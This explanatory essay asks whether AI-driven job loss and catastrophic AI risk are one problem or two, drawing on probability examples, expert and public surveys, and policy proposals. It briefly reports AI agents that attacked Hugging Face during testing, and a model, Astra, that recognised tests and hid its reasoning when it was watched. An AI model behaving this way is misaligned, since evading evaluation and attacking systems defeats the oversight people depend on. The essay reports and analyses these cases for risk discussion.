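Some replies to the LessWrong version of Grace's essay object that she has added a second problem to unemployment. Even if one person owned all the AI systems and those systems did every job, that person and their family would still have food. For everyone to die, the systems would have to act against their owner too, which isn't a matter of employment. In the comments on *In defense of technological unemployment*, another LessWrong post, the user Habryka makes a similar point about AI systems that take people's property by force. If that counts as unemployment, he says, then so do wars and violent revolutions, since enemies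 who could trade wouldn't need to fight.

Grace's *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), published two days earlier, separates two changes. One is that thinking, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains, becomes cheap and abundant. The other is the arrival of huge numbers of new agents whose values nobody knows. She thinks neither would probably threaten extinction alone, and that cheap thinking could be very good for people. But it is enough to displace workers, even if it comes from obedient tools. Her two essays together therefore imply that mass job loss needs fewer things to go wrong than extinction does.

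### What if everyone kept a job?

The imaginary law that bans employers from replacing workers with machines can now be tried against each path to catastrophe in turn.

A court in Hangzhou, China, has come fairly close to imposing such a ban. Biarella (2026), in *Landmark ruling in China*, describes the case of Zhou, who checked the output of large language models at a technology company. The company decided that the models could do much of this work and offered him a lower post with about 40% less pay. When he refused, it dismissed him. The court ruled that replacing a worker with AI was not a lawful reason for dismissal. TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs* calls this the most direct legal precedent so far for protecting jobs from AI.

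The ruling protected Zhou, but it didn't require the company to hire anyone else or stop using its models. A ban on layoffs would therefore miss much of the harm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. For a proper test, the imaginary law has to guarantee a job to everyone who wants one.

**A misaligned system could still take control** if the law guaranteed people's jobs. Developers would still train and test AI systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A guaranteed job also wouldn't make the person doing it necessary. Hostile AI systems would have a reason to spare the people who ran their power stations only until machines could do the work, even if the law kept those people in their jobs afterwards.

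**Someone uses AI to kill on a vast scale.** The law would not apply to a terrorist who wanted AI's help with a pathogen, since he isn't replacing an employee.

Even if the law kept soldiers in the army, a small group could seize power, because a general could add enough drones that the soldiers' consent would no longer be needed.

**People gradually lose influence.** The law would slow this down because people would still earn wages and companies would still want them as customers. But people could keep their jobs and still lose influence over decisions, like a loan officer who approves whatever her AI assistant recommends.

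Whittlestone suggests asking whether some jobs, such as those in politics or infrastructure, should stay human so that humanity keeps important kinds of power. She notes that this makes less sense if the aim is to protect individual workers, because it is hard to say why some jobs should matter more than others. Keeping Zhou employed, for example, protects his income, but it protects the public only if the company acts on the errors he finds.

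In one scenario, mass unemployment leads to civil war. The law would prevent the unemployment, but people might still fight over AI for other reasons, such as who controls it.

At least three of these five paths therefore remain open even with no job losses, and the gradual one remains partly open.

### What if alignment were solved?

The opposite test is to assume that AI is safe and see which harms of job loss remain. The result depends on what "aligned" means. According to a reply to Grace, it would be enough for AI to obey its developer, even if it did not care about human flourishing. The assumption here is that every AI system reliably does what the person or organisation operating it wants.

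Even if AI systems were aligned, workers could lose their income, status and bargaining power. They might lose them sooner, because employers would have fewer reasons to keep people on to watch for mistakes or misbehaviour. A company that wanted to cut its wage bill could give the work of 500 people to an aligned system that would do it well.

If AI were fully aligned, a takeover by misaligned AI would be impossible by definition, but the dangers from people would remain. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system pursues human goals, which may be malicious or thoughtless. The paper adds that control over such a system would give a few people more power than anyone could plausibly be trusted with. A military system with a secret loyalty, for example, would be aligned with the wrong person.

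Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even if each system did what its designers intended. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that the convincing versions depend on either misaligned AI or power concentrating among a few people. It argues that people with good AI advisers would see the danger coming, and that those who owned property could have AI invest it for them.

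That argument is persuasive for people who have property and their own advisers, but less so for a citizen whose welfare office uses a system aligned to the office. The system could carry out the office's policy perfectly while she lost all say over that policy. Some would call this concentrated power, but there might be no dictator, only institutions whose nominal heads approved what their systems proposed. The disagreement is partly about whether those heads would notice they had lost control and take it back, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

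The answer would change under a stronger kind of alignment, in which AI systems cared about people in general and not only about their operators' instructions. Such systems would refuse to help a terrorist or a plotter, and might warn citizens who were losing influence. People without work could still be well fed, but they might miss being needed, which even a benevolent AI couldn't easily fix.

The table compares the results of the two tests, using the weaker kind of alignment.

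| | Everyone who wants a job has one | Every AI system does what its operator wants |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system takes control | Still possible | Prevented |
| Someone uses AI to kill on a vast scale | Still possible | Still possible |
| A small group seizes power | Still possible | Still possible |
| People gradually lose influence | Still possible, but slower | Disputed |
| Mass unemployment leads to civil war | Prevented | Still possible |
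| Workers lose income, status and bargaining power | Partly prevented | Still possible, perhaps sooner |

Job loss and catastrophic risk need different remedies. Most of the catastrophic risks would remain even if a government guaranteed jobs, and AI would still put accountants out of work after a laboratory solved alignment.

### Why the two risks could rise together

Job loss and catastrophe can be separate in this way and still tend to occur in the same futures. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in a 1956 book that if two kinds of event occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a barometer, whose mercury often falls before a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, so the storm is just as likely if the barometer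 is broken.

Human-level AI could be the drop in pressure. Take the invented numbers from the earlier example, but lower the chance of catastrophe without human-level AI from 1% to 0.5%. Human-level AI still has a 50% chance of arriving. With it, mass job loss has a 60% chance and catastrophe 10%. Without it, mass job loss has a 5% chance. The two harms again have no other connection. The overall chance of catastrophe is then:

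0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 5.25%, or about 5.3%

The overall chance of mass job loss is 32.5%, and 30 of those percentage points come from worlds with human-level AI. As before, seeing mass job loss would therefore raise the chance that human-level AI had arrived to about 92% and the chance of catastrophe to about 9.3%.

Someone who saw the layoffs would be right to worry more about catastrophe. But a law that prevented every layoff would leave the chance of catastrophe at 5.3%, because it wouldn't affect whether human-level AI arrived or what the AI did.

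The law would also remove mass job loss as a warning sign. Without the law, a society that reached the date with no mass job loss could lower its estimate of the risk of catastrophe to about 3.3%, because human-level AI had probably not arrived. If the law were in force, full employment would not be evidence of whether human-level AI had arrived, so the estimate would have to stay at 5.3%.

Observing that something hasn't happened is therefore different from preventing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an approach, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that explains causation through interventions, or changes made from outside a process. The layoff law is an intervention. If preventing job loss doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, job loss was not a cause of it.

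Another test is whether job loss changes the estimated chance of catastrophe once the common cause is known. In the example, someone who already knows that human-level AI has arrived puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, with or without layoffs. Philosophers say the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

The real world is unlikely to be that tidy. Mass job loss could itself make catastrophe more likely, through civil war or gradual disempowerment. To add this to the example, suppose that once human-level AI arrives, the chance of catastrophe is 12% with mass job loss and 7% without it. The average is still 10%, and the overall chance is still 5.3%. But preventing all job losses would now lower it:

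0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 3.75%, or about 3.8%

In this version, protecting jobs removes more than a quarter of the risk, but not all of it. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and a correlation between the two harms couldn't settle the question because both versions produce one.

Fierce competition may be a second common cause, since it could push employers to cut staff quickly and AI companies to cut safety testing. If so, fast layoffs would suggest fierce competition, and therefore a higher risk of catastrophe, even to someone who already knew that human-level AI had arrived.

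### The answer in each sense of "independent"

The risk of catastrophe doesn't causally depend on job loss, because misuse, coups and a misaligned takeover could all happen while everyone had work. Gradual disempowerment is an exception. Job loss may make it more likely, but is also part of it, since losing economic influence is part of what it means to be disempowered. Grace's claim that job loss and catastrophe are the same problem fits this case best.

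The two risks are linked because job loss can be evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If AI systems began to replace people across most occupations, that would be good evidence that they were approaching human level, and so a reason to take the catastrophic risks more seriously. Layoffs would be much weaker evidence if they came from a recession or from narrow software such as medical billing programs.

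In practical terms, whether job loss and catastrophe are one problem or two depends on the remedy. Guaranteeing jobs would leave most of the risk of catastrophe, and solving alignment would leave most of the risk of job loss, but making human-level AI less likely would reduce both. In the original example, lowering the chance of human-level AI from 50% to 25% would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 5.3% to 2.9% and the chance of mass job loss from 32.5% to about 19%. It would also halve the chance of any benefits human-level AI might bring.

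Readers can reasonably disagree about Grace's third premise, that people will fail to make AI agents want the right things. One reply to her essay calls the difficulty of alignment the crux. If alignment is hard, the same agents that outcompete people for wages may also outcompete them for land, votes and security, and much of the danger can fairly be called one problem. If it is easy, the owners of AI gain what workers lose, and mass job loss is mainly a question of how people share wealth and power.

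Intermediate positions are also possible. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power would help AI agents achieve their goals, they would completely disempower humanity to get it only if they cared little enough about the consequences. An agent with somewhat wrong goals might take a great many jobs and contracts without being willing to go that far.

Even if Grace's premise is false, AI could cause a catastrophe without causing unemployment. A terrorist or would-be dictator would want AI that obeys, and could use it to cause one even if no one had lost their job.

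## How do experts and the public weigh the two concerns?

Katja Grace, who argues that job loss and extinction are often the same problem, leads a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The latest results came out in September 2026. Surveys like this can show what people believe about each danger and whether those who worry about one also worry about the other, but not how large either danger is.

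### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, almost two years before the results appeared.

The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high estimates. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

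AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2098. When asked about every task instead, with machines doing each one better and more cheaply than people, they gave the same chance by 2042. These answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

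Both dates have moved closer. In 2022 the date for tasks was 2059, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives that year's date for occupations as 2164. But both questions are about what machines could do, not how many people would be out of work. The survey gives a probability for catastrophe but only a date for automation, so the two can't be compared directly.

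A question about the next thirty years allows a more direct comparison. Between 69% and 72% of researchers thought growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about as many said the same of misuse, in which dangerous groups use AI to get powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer, 46%, said so of misalignment, in which a powerful AI system has badly set goals. False information ranked highest, at 83%.

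Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about the fake videos she sees every week.

A newer but much smaller survey also found more worry about people than about machines. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, after the summer's break-ins. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that most saw the main risks in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. Even so, 30.4% found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in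 the long run. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and they may have had different views from those who did. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions in an earlier round and declined. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates how worried the field is. But it probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, where some of the most alarmed people work, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts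 used to find researchers.

A survey at a Harvard University event on AI risk is an extreme example of the effect of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean estimate of 16.2% on a nearly identical question.

The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In 2023, the median was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second can't be more likely than the first, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. AI Impacts assigns different versions of its questions at random, according to its *FAQ*, so differences between versions don't come from differences between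 the people answering. Many respondents apparently don't have a settled number in mind, and the wording influences the one they give.

### Rating both dangers on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the two concerns more directly. In this study, 272 experts judged 24 risks over the years 2025 to 2030, including dangerous AI capabilities and "inequality and unemployment". It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' responses.

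The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changed. When they assumed that governments and companies would take practical steps to reduce the risks, the chance stayed above 10% for only five. These included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentrated power, but also inequality and unemployment.

The study set a low bar for "catastrophic", so this result may not put job loss level with catastrophe in the usual sense. Either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion would count. Lost wages alone would pass the $100 billion threshold if slightly more than two million people each lost $50,000. Carlsmith cites an estimate of Covid-19's cost that is 160 times that threshold. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and the public, asked about an AI catastrophe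 in spring 2026, it defined one as killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report. That is about 800 million people.

*Unmitigated?*, a companion study (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), lists the five risks that the experts expected to do the most severe harm: dangerous capabilities, companies and states racing at the expense of safety, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Inequality and unemployment were not among them. So these experts thought serious economic harm was about as hard to prevent as several of the dangers that worry people on the catastrophe-first side, but they expected those dangers to do more damage.

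### Does expecting faster progress mean expecting more harm?

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

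The public also expects AI to spread more slowly at work than experts do. By 2030, the Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours, while the public's median forecast is 10%. These are not forecasts of job loss, because people would still be working the assisted hours.

Yet the public is more pessimistic about AI's effects. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults. If worry depended only on how fast people expect AI to progress, experts would be more worried than the public. But the two groups differ in many other ways, such as how much they trust AI companies and whether they earn their living from AI.

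A better way to test whether the two fears go together would be to compare people within one group. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Institute's expert panel, describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Such a system could displace many workers and might also be very dangerous. The paper says the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, though a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the summary may have misreported the answers. Averages and medians can't show whether the experts who gave the scenario the highest chance also expected the most unemployment and the most catastrophic harm.

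### Individual estimates

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He gave the figure in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% didn't seem unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

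Others give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented.

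These are opinions, and they aren't all about the same event. Hubinger's 10% covers extinction within ten years, while the AI Impacts median of 10% has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment. The difference is large. Someone who thought the risk was 10% in each of the next five decades would put the total at:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

A weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about one in ten of those days, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. Averaging many people's forecasts can cancel out individual errors, but if 1,489 researchers rely on the same few mistaken arguments, the average will be wrong too.

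Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert on its effects. The size of the catastrophic risk depends partly on how governments and armies react, and the number of jobs lost depends partly on wages, laws and what customers want. An AI researcher may know little about any of these. Still, the estimates are good evidence that people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, and that they disagree widely.

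### Why experts disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI's risks in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and technology executives. They used several language models to identify guests' conclusions about these risks, and the reasoning behind each conclusion, in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

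They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and 120 about employment, 66 optimistic and 36 pessimistic. The rest in both groups were neutral. They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and used the models to judge whether one person could hold both.

The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82.0% of pairs on existential risk, but in only 36.9% on employment. An optimist who says AI will create new jobs and a pessimist who says its profits will go to a few owners can both be right. LeCun's claim to Fridman that gradual development and countermeasures can manage the catastrophic risks is much harder to reconcile with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence permanently is effectively impossible.

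Koçak and colleagues also traced each contradiction back to its roots, the disagreements that don't follow from any other.

| Root of the disagreement | Existential risk | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The small remainder concerned definitions. On employment, the biggest question was whether AI will follow the historical pattern in which new jobs replace old ones. On existential risk, it was whether AI is something its makers design and can predict, or something with abilities and failures they can't foresee. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

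Some pairs did disagree about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. Evidence could help settle those questions. The two also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average requires urgent action to help those it harms, which evidence alone can't settle.

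Values may matter more than the table suggests. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about the same risk, but they didn't compare people more concerned about jobs with people more concerned about catastrophe. People in the latter two groups may agree on the forecasts and still disagree about which concern should come first.

The method has other limits. One podcast host chose the guests, so they aren't a representative sample of experts. They also spoke at very different times. Dalio appeared more than 300 episodes before Altman, so part of their disagreement may come from how much AI changed in between. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to fill in at least one premise the speaker left unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked how well the models had extracted the arguments, not how well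 the models had judged which ones conflicted.

If most of the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, more evidence should help, though perhaps not quickly. Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which experts on opposite sides of the AI risk debate worked together for months. These experts also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, but their views barely converged.

### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

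Several organisations polled Americans soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown put human extinction in the news. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

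A Quinnipiac University Poll of adults nationwide, published on 30 September as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This 73% isn't directly comparable with Politico's 63%, because Quinnipiac asked about concern and Politico about likelihood, and someone can be very concerned about a 5% chance of dying. Neither figure can be converted into a probability, since one person's "moderate" risk may be 5% and another's 40%.

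The news may have pushed these numbers up, but it doesn't explain all of the public's pessimism. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and that figure had hardly changed since March, before the summer's incidents.

Like the researchers, the public worries more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most people worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

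The share of people who say they want to stop AI depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In the CBS poll, very few wanted to stop AI completely. People seem to favour slowing down when they can choose it, a preference that a poll with only "pause" and "continue" can't measure.

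### Jobs and survival in the same polls

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about both concerns in a poll they published as the November midterm elections approached. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both.

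Many people hold both concerns at once. This fits the Zurich experiments, in which alarming headlines about extinction didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, and said people could relate to it.

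The CBS poll gives more direct evidence that the concerns tend to go together. People who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other respects, and views on jobs separated optimists from pessimists better than age or party did.

These people may expect AI to become very capable, and so expect more of every effect it could have. That expectation would be a common cause of both concerns, like the one in the barometer example. They might also distrust AI companies, or dislike a technology that threatens their income and so believe the worst about it. The poll results don't show which explanation is right. If the reason is distrust, the pattern is evidence about the companies' reputation, but not about whether job loss and catastrophe would occur together.

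Nor do the AP-NORC answers show which concern people would put first, because respondents didn't have to choose between them.

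## Which policies address one concern, and which address both?

In the AP-NORC poll, most Americans wanted the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. Most of the usual proposals help with only one of these goals. The main exceptions are proposals to change which AI systems companies build.

### Income support, retraining and taxes on automation

The simplest form of income support is a universal basic income, in which the state pays every adult a fixed amount whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government now spends. Paying only people who lose their jobs to AI would cost much less, but it would exclude graduates whom employers never hired.

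Much of the government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, so the money could shrink just as more people needed it. One answer is to tax automation. Suppose a clerk earns $60,000, payroll taxes and insurance add $10,000, and software can do her work for $65,000. Her employer saves $5,000 by replacing her, although she would be cheaper than the software without the taxes and insurance. A $6,000 tax on the software would save her job, but not if the software's price later fell to $5,000. Human-level AI might well be that cheap. Retraining has a similar limit, since a clerk who learns bookkeeping has a new career only until AI can do that too.

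These policies would do very little to prevent a loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test and had not replaced any workers, so OpenAI would have owed no automation tax on them. A very high tax might shrink the market for agents and give companies less reason to build them, but armies and AI laboratories would still want them.

A basic income would not give people power either, as Whittlestone points out. She would like economic and political models that tie power less closely to work, though she says she doesn't really know how to think about what they would look like. In the meantime, governments could watch for the danger by measuring AI's share of GDP. Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people economically relevant, and they also want stronger democratic institutions. People would then still have bargaining power if a future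 parliament tried to cut their payments.

### Alignment research, security and safety testing

Alignment work, protecting models from theft and testing them for dangerous abilities could prevent a catastrophe without saving jobs. If these efforts fully succeeded, they might even speed up job losses. For example, an insurer that had kept 30 of its 100 claims staff to check an AI system's decisions would no longer need those 30.

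That justifies preparing for displacement but not neglecting alignment, because the same research could prevent an AI system from causing much more serious harm than misjudging a claim. Safety testing might delay a model's release by a few months, which would give workers a little more time, but not enough to retrain for a job such as nursing.

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She adds that OpenAI has said in its rules since 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. So testing may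 not prevent much unless somebody outside the company can block a release.

### Aguirre's proposal for tool AI

Aguirre wants companies to build tool AI, which helps people with tasks they direct and doesn't combine autonomy, generality and high ability. He would allow a highly capable program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, or a general system that answers questions without taking actions. Systems with two of the three properties would need more care. He doesn't claim that every tool is safe. On the Keep the Future Human website, he says that a chainsaw can injure its owner but, unlike a pet tiger, won't attack him.

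To keep companies from combining the three properties, Aguirre would start with computing power. Developers would have to report how much computation they use to train and run their models, and governments would set hard limits on both. Security features built into AI chips would help enforce the limits. He thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised hardware.

A limit on running models would matter even if somebody had already trained a human-level system. If each data centre were limited to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, it could run at most a million copies at Karnofsky's assumed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy, compared with the 317 million in his calculation.

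A fixed limit on training computation would weaken as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that needs 1,000 times the limit today would fit under it in about ten years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or find another safeguard before then.

Aguirre would also impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three properties. They would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools rather than agents.

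Some critics consider broad liability unreasonable. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* notes that the United States has eliminated or severely limited the liability of railway, telecommunications, electricity and internet companies for what their customers do. If most industries come to rely on a few AI models, no company could bear the risk of paying for every misuse. But the essay accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes during internal testing and harms people. Even this narrower rule would have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

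Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Imagine that an agent would earn a company $2 million more than a tool would, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is:

$50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million

A company that had to pay in full would choose the tool. But a company worth only $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $1 million and it would choose the agent. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects more generally that insurance and liability rely on compensating victims afterwards, which is impossible if nobody survives. It calls for licensing and independent tests before release. Aguirre's remaining measure is similar. He wants tiered regulation that requires developers of the most capable systems to guarantee, before building them, that the systems are safe and controllable.

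### "A Better Path for AI"

Aguirre returned to the subject in May 2026 with an essay series, "A Better Path for AI". In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast about the essays, he describes races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. He thinks these races can concentrate power and undermine people's ability to direct their own lives. In his account, job displacement and loss of control both result from these races, so he doesn't have to choose which concern to address.

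The essays' practical proposals are close to his earlier ones. According to the announcement, which Donline (2026) reposted, the proposals link a developer's responsibility to how autonomous its system is, and increase oversight as capability and risk grow. The essays also argue that tool AI can compete economically, which matters because companies will resist a policy that makes their products worse.

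The series builds on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which people with different priorities had already supported. The declaration opposes building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public broadly accepts it, and it calls for democratic consent to changes in how people work. InfoCom's *Συμμαχία ηγετών υπογράφει διακήρυξη ζητώντας όρια στην ανάπτυξη της ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Acemoglu signed the declaration, although he doesn't think a machine that kills everyone is the main threat. Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* lists the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest trade union federation, among its supporters.

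Tool AI would protect jobs only partly. If an AI assistant let each accountant do five times as much work and clients wanted twice as much accounting, a firm with ten accountants would need only four. Aguirre accepts that tools will be highly disruptive, but he aims his limits at systems that could replace the remaining four as well.

### Other reasons not to aim for AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on either job losses or extinction. They think AGI is a bad scientific goal because researchers often mean different things by the term, and vague goals produce claims that nobody can test. A team that tries to detect a particular cancer in scans can clearly fail, but it is hard to show that a team hasn't moved closer to AGI.

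They also argue that money and prestige can lead researchers to adopt goals with little scientific or social merit, such as getting the top score on a popular test or meeting OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

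*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* advises researchers to pursue more specific goals. This could reduce both catastrophic risk and job losses if it led fewer people to work on general replacements for humans. But a company expecting enormous profits from AGI can ignore the advice. A specific goal can also be harmful. Automating everything a call centre does is much more specific than building AGI, but it would put everyone who works there out of a job.

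Economists who favour AI that complements workers are mainly concerned with wages and bargaining power. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford payroll study, argued in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap" that researchers, companies and governments have too much incentive to build AI that imitates people and too little to build AI that extends what they can do. Workers whom machines can replace lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the gains. He also thinks imitation limits progress, because automating every job in ancient Greece would have given people plenty of pottery and tunics but no modern medicine.

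Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want developers to create new tasks for people. For example, a hospital might use AI to help nurses diagnose conditions that only doctors can diagnose now, which would make nurses more valuable.

These economists and Aguirre would sometimes disagree about a product. An autonomous agent that ran a delivery network and created thousands of well-paid jobs would meet the economists' aim, but it might combine the properties Aguirre wants to keep apart. He would object less to a program that took no actions by itself but let one lawyer do the work of ten, even though the other nine could lose their jobs.

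*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends tools over agents for another reason. It draws on the philosopher Ivan Illich's idea of "convivial" tools, which make people more independent and stay under their users' control. Unlike the economists, it doesn't treat paid work as something to preserve. It suggests that people should base their identity less on their jobs, as retired people do.

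### Sanders's bills

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has campaigned on both concerns. Gairola (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*, reports that Sanders warned in February of existential risks and of mass unemployment, with nearly 100 million jobs at risk. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez then proposed a halt to building AI data centres. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), the halt would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and that workers shared in the gains, and until AI no longer raised electricity prices or harmed communities and the environment.

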